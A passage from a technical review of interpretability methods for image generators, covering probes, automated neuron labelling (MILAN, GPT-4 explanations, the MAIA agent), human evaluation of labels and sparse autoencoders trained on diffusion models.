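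A generator can also depend on outputs that interfere with a test of its hidden state. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, trained their own diffusion transformers and tested how well each layer's activations could be used to match corresponding points in two photographs, such as the same part of an animal. Zeroing one type of output in the early layers improved the matching but raised the network's prediction error from 0.3852 to 0.4176.

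Matching was best in the middle layers and declined in later ones. Adding a trainable linear layer to the test removed much of the decline, so the later layers still contained most of the information, but in a form that was harder to read.

How well a probe can read a hidden state also depends on what the network is trained to predict. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that linear probes identify a picture's class much better in a network trained to predict clean pixels than in one trained to predict a mixture of pixels and noise. A low probe score in one layer or one model is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

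*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that, in two small language models, the features behind a probe's score were mostly different from those that drove the generated text. The proportion may differ in image generators, but the result is a reason to follow each probe with an intervention.

### Predicting quality after five steps

Prediction is enough for some purposes. People who use image generators often make several pictures from one prompt and keep the best, which wastes most of the computation. In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to identify the best candidates early. They study the generators SDXL, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image.

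The probe is a small convolutional network that reads cross-attention maps, one for each word of the prompt. In one failed picture, the map for "building blocks" was scattered across the scene early in generation, and the blocks never appeared. The probe learns from 15,000 prompts to predict the score that ImageReward, a network that estimates human preferences, will assign to the finished picture. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores.

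Cui and colleagues then ranked pictures from 5,000 new prompts. The table gives the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen picture from the better half above one from the worse half. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Generator | Step 1 of 25 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement comes by step 5, which the researchers use as their default. Choosing among ten candidates then takes 42.6 seconds instead of 147. But the researchers chose test pictures to cover a wide range of scores, and very good and very bad pictures are easier to tell apart than typical ones.

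The probe could also succeed partly by recognising difficult prompts, since a long list of objects is likely to produce a worse picture whatever the starting noise. Having the probe choose among ten pictures for the same prompt rules this out. For SDXL, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.71 for a random choice to 0.82 for the probe's choice, so the attention maps carry information about the individual picture. For FLUX.1, it rose only from 1.02 to 1.06. The ten FLUX.1 candidates may have differed less, or more of the probe's accuracy on that model may have come from the prompt.

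Cui and colleagues don't alter the attention maps, so we don't know whether scattered attention causes bad pictures or whether both result from something else. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) gives a similar warning about probes on diffusion models that plan a car's path. Cui's probe also learns ImageReward's preferences, including any that people don't share, much as GANalyze inherits MemNet's.

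### From probe to intervention with DreamReader

The toolkit DreamReader, by Prakash and colleagues, makes it easier to go from prediction to intervention. A researcher specifies the prompts, the part of a diffusion model to change and the denoising steps, and the program runs the experiment and records the results. One of its methods trains a small nonlinear probe on activations, then changes the activations along the probe's gradient, as Chen's group did with linear probes. Hewitt and Liang's results are a reason for caution, because a flexible probe can fit its labels without revealing much about the model it reads. Following the gradient could then change the probe's prediction without changing the picture's content.

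The toolkit's two case studies use other steering methods, so they don't test this one. In one, the researchers used about 1,000 pairs of prompts, with and without spectacles, to train a small adjustment to the activations that would add spectacles to SDXL-Turbo's pictures. For the lion Simba, the adjustment worked in the first part of the U-Net. For Jack Sparrow, it worked best in the last part, but there the picture's measured match to the prompt fell from 0.32 to 0.25. Other prompts remained difficult. The right place in the network to intervene may therefore vary from picture to picture.

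Researchers must also choose the property a probe will detect before training it. Yamamoto and colleagues identify this dependence on predefined tasks as a main limitation of probes, and instead train a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations.

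## Language models name the parts, and the question of who checks them, 2021–2026

A segmentation model can label a unit only with a class on its list, and some units respond to things that hardly any list would include, such as the top edges of horizontal objects. Researchers therefore began using free-text descriptions. In 2021, Schwettmann and colleagues had people write descriptions for the latent space of a GAN, and researchers soon used neural networks to write them instead.

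### Descriptions in place of a list

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called MILAN. One of the paper's examples is a unit in a scene classifier that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. The label "grass" is too broad for this unit, and "animal" is wrong.

For each unit, a program collects the 15 pictures that excite it most and highlights the regions where it is most active. Call this collection E. MILAN then looks for the description d that maximises

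log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions with the words d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use those words for any unit at all. The difference is called pointwise mutual information. The second term penalizes phrases that would suit almost anything. At full strength it also penalizes ordinary words like "the", which makes the descriptions clumsy, so the researchers multiply it by 0.2.

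Suppose that "grass" has a probability of 0.12 given the regions and 0.02 in general, while the probabilities for "grass near animals" are 0.10 and 0.0005. An ordinary captioning network would output "grass" because it is slightly more probable given the regions. The weighted formula, with natural logarithms, gives "grass" a score of −2.12 + 0.78 = −1.34 and "grass near animals" a score of −2.30 + 1.52 = −0.78, so it selects the more specific phrase.

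Two networks estimate the probabilities. Both were trained on descriptions that people wrote for about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three people describing each unit. Two of the seven were versions of BigGAN, the generator used in GANalyze, and they accounted for 8,736 of the units. For these units, the highlighted regions are parts of pictures that BigGAN generated.

The researchers compared MILAN's descriptions with the human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. When MILAN was trained on 90% of a network's units and tested on the rest, it scored 0.49 and 0.52 on the two BigGANs and between 0.28 and 0.47 on four classifiers. But when it was trained only on classifiers, it scored 0.34 on BigGAN. Much of its success with generators therefore depended on human descriptions of the same generator. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates methods of this kind,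 also describes the need for a hand-labelled collection as a limit on where MILAN can be useful.

Two people describing the same BigGAN unit agreed with each other at only about 0.25, so it is hard to say what a good score would be. On classifiers that MILAN had not learned from, it scored 0.31 to 0.38, while labels from the segmentation method scored 0.21 to 0.25. Some of that advantage may reflect style, because MILAN learned to write from the same kind of paid workers whose descriptions served as the standard, while the segmentation method can produce only a single class name.

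MILAN also mislabeled some units. People described one BigGAN unit as "sea life", but MILAN's label was "similar color patterns". For a unit in another network that was active on crowds, MILAN's label was "athletes", which describes the surroundings rather than the highlighted part.

Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were useful for changing a network, but only with classifiers. They trained one on photographs, half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner, and then tested it on photographs with random names. It classified 58.8% of these correctly. Switching off 13 of the units that MILAN had described with words like "text" or "letter" raised its accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, or by 3.1 when the researchers decided how many units to switch off without using the photographs with random names. They didn't run this kind of experiment on BigGAN,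 so although the descriptions of its units match what people see in the highlighted regions, we don't know whether switching off the "dog noses" unit would remove noses from the images it generates.

### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

The next step came from work on text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) studied the language model GPT-2 XL and contributed a way to score an explanation without a human description to compare it with.

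Their method uses three models. The first is the subject model. The second, GPT-4, sees passages of text along with a neuron's activation at each word, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. The third, also GPT-4, is the simulator. It sees the explanation and some text, but not the activations, and predicts the activation at each word. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the simulated ones s:

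r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

where ā and s̄ are averages. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that the explanation is no help.

Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't". In the sentence "At the stop, don't stop", its activations are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8. If the explanation is "the word *stop*", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 8, 0 and 8, which gives a correlation of 0.61. The correct explanation would give 1. But if the test text contains only the words "don't stop", the broad explanation also gives 1, because "stop" never appears there without "don't" before it. The research group EleutherAI discusses a similar case and points out that simulation is biased towards explanations that cover everything the neuron responds to, even if they are too broad.

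OpenAI, where Bills's team worked, published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the model. Just over 1,000 of them (about one in 300) scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Explanations were worse for later layers and for larger subject models. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer, even on test text that included the passages that activate each neuron most. When Bills's team searched for easy-to-explain combinations of neurons, the average in that layer rose to 0.718. This is a reason to suspect that single neurons are often the wrong thing to name.

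A good correlation still doesn't establish that the explanation captures what the neuron does for the model. Bills and colleagues therefore also devised an intervention, which they called ablation scoring. They replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measure how much the model's output changes. The score is

1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

where D(simulated) is the average change in the output under this replacement, and D(average) is the change when the neuron is instead held at its average activation. If the output stays the same, the score is 1. If the simulated values do no better than the average, it is 0. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, but it takes so much computation that the researchers mostly used the correlation.

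Simulation also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a number for every word. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed a simpler test called *detection*. A language model reads the explanation and some whole passages, then predicts whether each passage activates the feature. They designed the test for sparse autoencoder features, which are inactive on nearly all text, so whether a feature is active matters more than how strongly.

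For example, a scorer might judge ten passages, five of which contain "don't stop" and activate the feature. Given the explanation "the word *stop*", it predicts that all five activate the feature, but also two passages about bus stops that don't. It is right about eight of the ten, and the two false positives show that the explanation is too broad. Some researchers also use the scorer's confidence to calculate the probability that a passage that activates the feature ranks above one that doesn't.

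The same test works with pictures in place of passages, but it doesn't directly check where in a picture the unit responds. If almost every tree in a generator's pictures stands beside a church, the label "church" would score nearly as well as "tree" for a unit that responds to trees, because the scorer only has to pick the right pictures. To check location in text, Paulo and colleagues use a second test, in which the scorer must say whether the right words have been marked. For pictures, measuring the overlap between a unit's map and a segmentation mask provides a similar check.

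Paulo and colleagues also found a feature that, when activated, makes the language model produce words to do with reputation. But the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. They suggest describing such features by their effect, and scoring each description by how much easier it is to guess from text produced with the feature switched on. This approach seems better suited to work on image generators, where people mostly want to know what a unit puts into the picture.

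Scores from different projects are hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices made in setting up the pipeline. A difference in scores between two generators could therefore come from the choice of scorer or test examples.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

MILAN and Bills's explainer both write a description from a fixed set of examples. If the top photographs all show a tree by a church wall, neither system can look for a photograph of a tree without the wall. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a system built to do this kind of follow-up.

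MAIA is a vision-language model, GPT-4V, with a set of tools that it operates by writing short programs. For a single unit, it typically works like this:

1. It retrieves the 15 photographs that activate the unit most, and forms a first hypothesis.
2. It writes prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which draws test pictures. For a unit that seemed to respond to bow ties, MAIA asked for one on a pet and one on a child.
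3. It has a second network edit a picture, for example by replacing the bow tie with a plain shirt.
4. It reads the unit's activation for each picture, revises the hypothesis and repeats the cycle until it settles on a description.

A drop in activation when only the bow tie changes is good evidence that the unit responds to bow ties and not to pets in clothes. To limit confirmation bias, MAIA can also prompt a new instance of GPT-4V, which has no access to the earlier experiments, to describe what the highlighted regions have in common.

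The models being interpreted were the classifier ResNet-152 and two networks that encode images for other uses, DINO and the image half of CLIP. None of them generates images. Stable Diffusion was only a tool in the study, much like the generator that Nguyen's group used in 2016 to visualize the units of a classifier.

MAIA's image tools introduced errors of their own. Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes drew a flag when MAIA prompted it for a flagpole without one, and the editing network sometimes removed the wrong object. MAIA's descriptions became more accurate when the researchers replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the stronger DALL-E 3, so some of the earlier mistakes had come from the generator, not from MAIA's reasoning.

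To compare descriptions by MAIA, MILAN and human experts, Rott Shaham and colleagues had GPT-4 write seven prompts for each description for pictures that should excite the unit if the description is right, and seven for unrelated pictures. This gave 42 prompts per unit. Another copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts that fitted each description best and the seven that fitted it least. DALL-E 3 drew the pictures, and the researchers measured the unit's activations.

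Pooling the prompts makes the test stricter. Suppose a unit responds to trains and dogs, but its description mentions only trains. If another method's description includes dogs, a dog picture may end up among the supposedly unrelated ones and activate the unit. The test won't reveal the omission if none of the methods' descriptions include dogs. MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's for all three subject models and were often about as good as the experts'.

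A practical test gave similar results. The researchers trained a classifier on four breeds of dog, each usually shown against its own type of background. They asked MAIA to find units that responded to a breed whatever the background. MAIA chose 22 of 50 units, and a simple classifier using only these correctly labelled 83.7% of new pictures with the backgrounds swapped. The original network scored 73.1%, a classifier using 22 random units 70.5%, and one using units chosen with MILAN 78.6%. This is better evidence than a similarity score, because a description that merely sounded right would not have helped choose the units.

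Later systems have kept MAIA's design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools for a new agent that examines classifiers and can run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs MAIA on vision-language models small enough for a researcher's own computer, and has it conclude after 25 rounds of experiments.

### Units with a known answer

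Nobody knows the correct description of a real unit, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also made 85 artificial units. Each is a program that uses a segmentation model to look for a concept in a picture and returns the model's confidence as its activation. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. MAIA had to describe these units without seeing the programs. Human judges then saw the true description and chose which of two competing descriptions was closer to it.

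The judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons. Human experts had described a quarter of the units with the same tools, and the judges preferred MAIA's description to theirs in 53% of comparisons, close to an even split. These results show that the method can recover a true answer when there is a simple one, but they don't measure how often it was right, since the better of two descriptions may still be wrong.

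The artificial units belong to a wider effort called FIND, which Schwettmann and colleagues published in 2023. MIT CSAIL's web page for the project, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), explains that FIND is a collection of test systems whose inner structure is known, many of which are not visual. An interpreter chooses inputs, observes the outputs and writes a description, which a program then evaluates. If an interpreter fails on these systems, there is little reason to trust it on a real network.

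Success is less conclusive, because the artificial vision units contain only concepts that a segmentation model can already find. They can't include a unit as awkward as one that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. They also imitate units that recognise something in a picture, not units that help draw it. A comparable test for generators would need an artificial generator with a unit built to draw something specific, such as leaves, by a method known exactly to whoever built it.

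### Amplifying a feature on a blank picture

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) start from an intervention instead of pictures that activate a feature. They study the vision encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. A vision encoder turns a picture into activations, which the attached language model uses to answer questions about the picture. The researchers first train a sparse autoencoder on each encoder to obtain a dictionary of 8,192 features.

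They then show the encoder a plain white picture. At one layer, they add a feature's direction d to the activation h at every position:

h ← h + αd

where α sets the strength. The language model receives the result as if it came from an ordinary picture, and the researchers ask what it sees. If the feature stands for branches, the language model should describe branches, although the picture is blank.

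The table gives each description's score, which is the probability that a picture Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated from it activates the feature more than a random photograph does. A score of 0.5 is chance level. The usual method shows the language model the five photographs that activate the feature most, here with the active regions coloured in.

| What the language model receives | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
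|---|---|---|
| Blank picture with the feature added | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Five top photographs | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Five top photographs with the feature added | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The blank picture alone gave clearly worse descriptions than the photographs, but adding the feature to the photographs gave better descriptions than either alone. Larger language models produced better descriptions. Random directions led to much worse ones, so the descriptions don't come from the question alone.

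Using a blank picture can also correct a mistake that photographs make more likely. For one feature, the photographs led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank picture led to a description of thin, intertwining branches with dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features for which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. For InternVL3, there were 125 cases in which the phot­ograph-based description named an animal and the blank-picture description named a background.

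That figure overstates the problem because the researchers chose features on which the methods disagreed. Covering the inactive parts of the photographs also reduced the count from 125 to 19. Still, top photographs of birds on branches aren't enough to tell whether a feature responds to the birds or the branches.

It is also unclear whether the concept the language model reports comes from the encoder or from the language model itself. A direction added to every position of a blank picture may never occur in ordinary use, and the answer is the language model's best guess at describing it. The method gives causal evidence about the encoder and language model together, but weaker evidence about the encoder alone.

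MILAN was the only one of these interpreters to describe units of an image generator. Researchers have since used language models to label features of the diffusion model FLUX, and Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to read a generator's activations directly.

### What happens away from the top pictures

Most human checks of labels, like the one in GAN Dissection, used only the pictures that activated a unit most strongly. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead measured the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across a whole collection of photographs. A label scores lower on this measure if the concept often appears while the unit is inactive, or if the unit is often active when the concept is absent.

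Having three people check every photograph would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample would not work for a label such as "lizard", because 90 random photographs may not include one. The researchers therefore chose photographs that activated the unit and that SigLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, rated likely to contain the concept. They then weighted each photograph to correct for its higher chance of selection, so the estimate still applied to the whole collection.

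Human error is a bigger problem than it sounds. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time. Suppose 10 photographs in 1,000 contain a lizard. Workers with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them, but they would also mark about 129 of the other 990. Oikarinen and colleagues correct for this with Bayes' rule, which takes into account how rare the concept is. If one photograph in a hundred contains a lizard and two workers both say they see one, the probability that it is there is still only

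(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

These two techniques cut the study's estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. The study covered 100 units in each of two classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with two raters for each of 90 photographs per label. The table gives the average correlation for each method, calculated with a fixed estimate of how rare concepts are.

| Method | Source of the label | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
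|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fixed list, fitted to all activations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Fixed list, matched by CLIP | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language models, from top pictures | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| INVERT | Class names from the dataset | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| MAIA | Agent with experiments | 0.122 | 0.094 |

The best-performing method chooses from a fixed list, although free text was supposed to overcome the limits of such lists. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best because it is designed to fit the whole range of a unit's activations. The language-model methods focus on the strongest activations, which tends to make their descriptions too specific. Their results were also less consistent, with some very accurate descriptions and some poor ones. MAIA had to be rerun on about 10 of the 100 ResNet units and 20 of the transformer units because it returned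 no description the first time. It cost $65 for the ResNet units and $116 for the transformer units.

This result may be biased, because the winning method takes its labels from SigLIP, which also helped choose the photographs. In a second version of the analysis, SigLIP also supplied the estimate of whether a concept was present before the workers' votes were counted, and the winner's lead over the runner-up grew on both networks. The method also led without those estimates, so the ranking at the top is probably right, but using a different network to choose the photographs would be safer.

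All the correlations are low. At 0.18, a label accounts for about 3% of the variation in a unit's activation. Workers' mistakes explain part of this, and no single yes-or-no concept could capture how strongly a unit responds. Even so, anyone using one of these labels to predict an ordinary activation would usually do badly. The published version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), increased the sample to three raters and 180 photographs per label, but still reported an expected error of 20% to 25% in the estimated correlations.

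The figures for MAIA were obtained with GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken. A stronger model would probably fail less often and design better experiments, but it would not automatically correct for MAIA's design choice of starting from the 15 photographs that produce the strongest activations.

### Can one opaque model vouch for another?

A model that labels a unit and then checks its own label can confirm its own mistake, as with the hedges that counted as trees. A second model can also confirm the mistake if both learned from similar photographs. Suppose nearly every dumbbell in those photographs has an arm holding it, and one of a generator's units draws arms. A vision-language model labels the unit "dumbbell". When a researcher switches the unit off, the arm disappears. A second network, which recognises dumbbells partly by the arm, then reports that the dumbbell has gone, so the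 wrong label passes a causal test.

Nobody can find the error by inspecting the two interpreters, because their activations are as hard to read as the generator's. Reading the label doesn't help either. A language model can produce a fluent phrase for a unit that draws arms, a unit that draws six unrelated things, or a unit that does nothing, and the reader can't tell from the phrase which kind of unit it describes. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that MILAN's labels come from another black-box model, which may behave unexpectedly far from its training data.

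In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued more generally that one model's explanation of another cannot be fully faithful. This is clearly true of short labels. A description that matched a unit on every possible input would have to be about as complicated as the unit's computation, so it wouldn't help anyone understand the unit. Any simpler description must be wrong on some inputs, and the reader usually doesn't know which ones.

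This is a strong argument against trusting labels without checking them, but a weaker one against using them at all, because a description can leave out a lot and still identify which unit to switch off. Someone does need to be able to find the errors that affect a given use.

Interventions are the most direct way to check machine-written descriptions of units. When Hernandez and colleagues switched off the "text" units of a classifier, its accuracy on misleading photographs rose, and that result doesn't depend on how MILAN works. But the dumbbell case shows that the outcome still has to be interpreted, and in large studies another network usually does this. MAIA's interventions also change the input picture, which a generator doesn't have. Testing a generator's units requires intervening on the activations themselves, and Bills's experience with ablation scoring suggests that researchers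 will be tempted to use a score that takes less compute.

Tests with known answers can reveal when an interpreter makes up a fluent explanation, because its explanation can be compared with the true one. But they will miss an error that the interpreter shares with the model it is explaining, unless someone built that error into the test. In MAIA's case, a segmentation model also determined how the artificial units behaved, so the "known" answers are only as accurate as that model.

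A person looking at the altered picture would recognise the dumbbell without its arm. People are slow, though, and paid workers who are wrong 13% of the time can seriously distort the score of a rare concept. Oikarinen and colleagues add that such workers may favour simple descriptions over correct ones that require expert knowledge. Someone who sees the label first may also accept it because it sounds reasonable. It would be better to have people describe what changed in the picture before they read the label.

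The best defense of using an opaque model as an interpreter is that its labels are predictions, which can be tested whatever their source. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a network trained to predict the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. The language model Gemini described what excites each neuron, and an image generator drew new pictures from the description. For 96.1% of the 205 neurons in area V4, these pictures drove the predicted response above the level that only 5% of natural images reach. Random pictures did so for about 10% of neurons. This is evidence that Gemini's descriptions are at least partly right, even if no one understands how Gemini produced them.

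However, this test shows only that pictures matching the description excite the neuron. It doesn't show whether other pictures would too, or whether every detail in the description matters. If the description is "a red, shiny apple" and the neuron responds to anything red, the pictures will still excite it and the description will pass. Any check that uses only pictures based on the label has the same weakness. A check also has to include cases where the label could fail, such as matt green apples and red buses, and someone has to think of these cases.

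Scale is also a problem, because a dictionary with thousands of features needs thousands of checks and people will examine only a few. The rest get an automatic score, and researchers tend to keep the labels that score best. Atkinson and Feucht mention the extreme possibility that explanations score well because one language model can decode what another has written, although a person would read them differently. Bills and colleagues looked for this and found that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. That is reassuring about GPT-4 in 2023, but researchers have to repeat the check whenever the explainer or the scorer changes.

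## Sparse autoencoders trained on diffusion models, 2024–2026

Some units, such as the one in GoogLeNet that responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, have no single meaning to label. Bills's team got much better scores by explaining combinations of neurons, and a *sparse autoencoder* searches for such combinations automatically. Researchers developed the method on language models and began applying it to diffusion models in 2024.

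### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*. A layer of Stable Diffusion may have 1,280 units, but pictures contain far more than 1,280 kinds of thing. Because any one picture contains only a few of them, a network can represent each kind by a pattern across many units and let the patterns overlap. The overlap causes little confusion as long as few patterns are active at once, but it makes each unit respond to many different kinds of thing.

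Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

h = Σ aⱼ fⱼ

where h is an activation of n numbers, fⱼ is the pattern for the jth thing and aⱼ is its strength. There are many more patterns than units, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any given input. Each pattern is a direction in the space of activations. If the hypothesis is right, we should be naming these directions instead of the units.

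### Rebuilding an activation from a few entries

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. Its encoder gives every entry in a dictionary a score, a sparsity rule sets all but a few scores to zero, and its decoder adds up the entries that remain:

s = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

h′ = W_dec s + b

Each column of W_dec is one entry, or *feature*. TopK keeps the k highest scores, and b is a learned offset. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖h − h′‖². An older version has no fixed k and adds a penalty, λΣ|sⱼ|, that pushes the scores towards zero. This autoencoder expands an activation, for example from 1,280 numbers to 5,120 scores, unlike the autoencoder in a latent diffusion model, which compresses a picture.

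Suppose a layer has three units and the dictionary has five entries. At one position in a picture of a church, the activation is (3.8, 3.4, 0.5). To keep the arithmetic simple, let b be zero, and let the encoder score each entry by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in the activation and adding the results.

| Entry | Direction | Score | After TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
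| Wall | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sky | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Door | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −1.64 | 0 |
| Person | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.88 | 0 |

The decoder computes 5.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.0 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) = (3.8, 3.4, 0). The first two units are exactly right and the third is off by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25.

The first unit's value of 3.8 is the sum of 3.0 from the tree and 0.8 from the wall. Other mixtures could give the same value, so we can't tell from that unit alone what is in the picture. Training uses no labels, so a person or another model has to add the names in the table afterwards.

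### Switching features on in SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo can generate an image in a single denoising step, which made it a convenient starting point. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained autoencoders on four of the 11 blocks through which the prompt enters its U-Net, choosing those with the greatest effect on the image. From 1.5 million prompts, they collected 384 million activations per block, one per prompt for each position in a 16-by-16 grid. Each activation was the block's output minus its input, so the autoencoder's features describe what that block adds. Their best autoencoders each had 5,120 features and kept 160 active at each position.

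To switch a feature on, they add its direction f to the block's contribution Δ at chosen positions:

Δ′ = Δ + Af

where A sets the strength at each position. A negative A subtracts the feature.

The researchers tested the features on 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a pig in one and a bunny in the other. Both pictures start from the same noise. A segmentation model marks the two animals, and a program ranks each feature by its share of the total activation inside the pig minus its share inside the bunny. The program then adds the top features to the bunny's picture while it is being generated, and subtracts some of the bunny's own. A good edit should make the picture match the pig prompt better without changing much else. The researchers measured the match with CLIP and the overall change with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures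 look.

For the same overall change, the features gave a better match than single neurons in eight of nine kinds of edit. They also did better than plain steering, which transfers the whole activation inside the mask. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often just moved elsewhere. Surkov and colleagues acknowledge that plain steering was also highly effective, and that the two methods converge as more features are transferred. The dictionary's main advantage here is allowing smaller changes.

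The blocks also seemed to have different roles. Features from one block in the second half of the U-Net were most useful for changing objects and details, and those from the next block were most useful for changing colour, material and style. An earlier block strongly affected composition when the researchers painted its features into pictures by hand, but the program rarely selected it in the benchmark. This may be because the two pictures in a pair start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so they already share most of their composition.

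### When layout and style are settled

Most diffusion models need many steps to generate an image. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step process in Stable Diffusion 1.4, at three places in the U-Net. To name the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used a chain of recognition models to outline and name the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if its map and the object's outline had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5, a much stricter threshold than the 0.05 used in GAN Dissection.

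They then used the named features to predict where the objects in 5,000 new prompts would appear. At the first step, when the decoded latent shows nothing recognisable, the predicted outlines matched the final ones with an IoU of about 0.26. As with probes, some of this match could come from position alone. The match improved until about the middle of the process, then levelled off.

To test the features' causal effects, researchers tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture by adding its features there and subtracting them elsewhere. They also added features for a cartoon look, a painted look and beach scenery across the whole picture. In the table, a style edit counts as a success if it raises the picture's CLIP similarity to the target at all.

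| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Choosing a quarter at random would succeed 25% of the time. Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the generator sets composition early and style in the middle, and that only small details of texture can change at the end.

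The result for composition is fairly convincing, although the comparison was uneven. The researchers set the intervention strength to 4,000 early on but only 400 in the middle, so the weaker intervention may explain some of the drop from 80% to 35%. However, Chen's group, which used probes instead of a dictionary, also couldn't effectively move an object by editing late activations.

The evidence on style is weaker. The scoring is lenient, since 78% of the final-stage edits passed even though they made only minor changes to texture. The researchers also picked the middle-stage style features by looking at the pictures that activated them, but for the other stages they took the features with the most similar labels. Those labels are names of objects and contain little information about style, so the early edits may have failed partly because they used the wrong features.

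Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, studied when concepts can enter a picture during generation, without using an autoencoder. They start a picture with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switch partway through to the same prompt with "an old person". A vision-language model then checks whether the person in the finished picture is old. They repeat this at every step, with different starting noise, to estimate the probability that a concept can still enter the picture. They tested about 800 descriptions on five generators, including SDXL and FLUX.1-dev.

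Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added early in generation. Age and gender could usually be added until about the middle, and accessories later still. The timing also depended on context. In SDXL, a baby could be added later to a playground scene than to one at a bus stop, where babies are less expected.

The two studies therefore disagree about style, but they measured different things. Sammani's group tested how late a change of prompt still works. Tinaz's group changed the activations directly, which may alter a picture's style even after the prompt has lost most of its influence. A slight cartoon look could also raise a similarity score without changing a model's yes-or-no answer. The studies also used different generators, and Sammani and colleagues found that the type of generator affects the timing. The finding that style comes in the middle is therefore a result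 about one intervention on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and may not hold generally. Sammani's categories don't include layout, so their results don't test the finding that composition comes first.

### Labelling the features of FLUX

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a much larger generator, FLUX.1 Schnell, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. Their first autoencoders explained over 60% of the variation in the activations, but more than 99% of the features were *dead*, meaning they almost never activated. This happened because most of the variation lies in a few dozen directions, so an autoencoder can reduce its error by describing only those. The researchers rescaled the activations so that every direction varied equally, which brought the share of dead features below 30%.

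Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the features with the explain-and-score method used for language models, adapted to images. It wrote the explanations and judged whether individual images fitted them.

The comparison included the network's own neurons and a second kind of dictionary, called ITDA. ITDA builds its dictionary from real activations instead of learning the entries, adding an activation whenever the existing entries can't reconstruct it well. Features from the autoencoder and ITDA scored similarly, and both scored higher than neurons overall, although a few neurons had exceptionally high scores.

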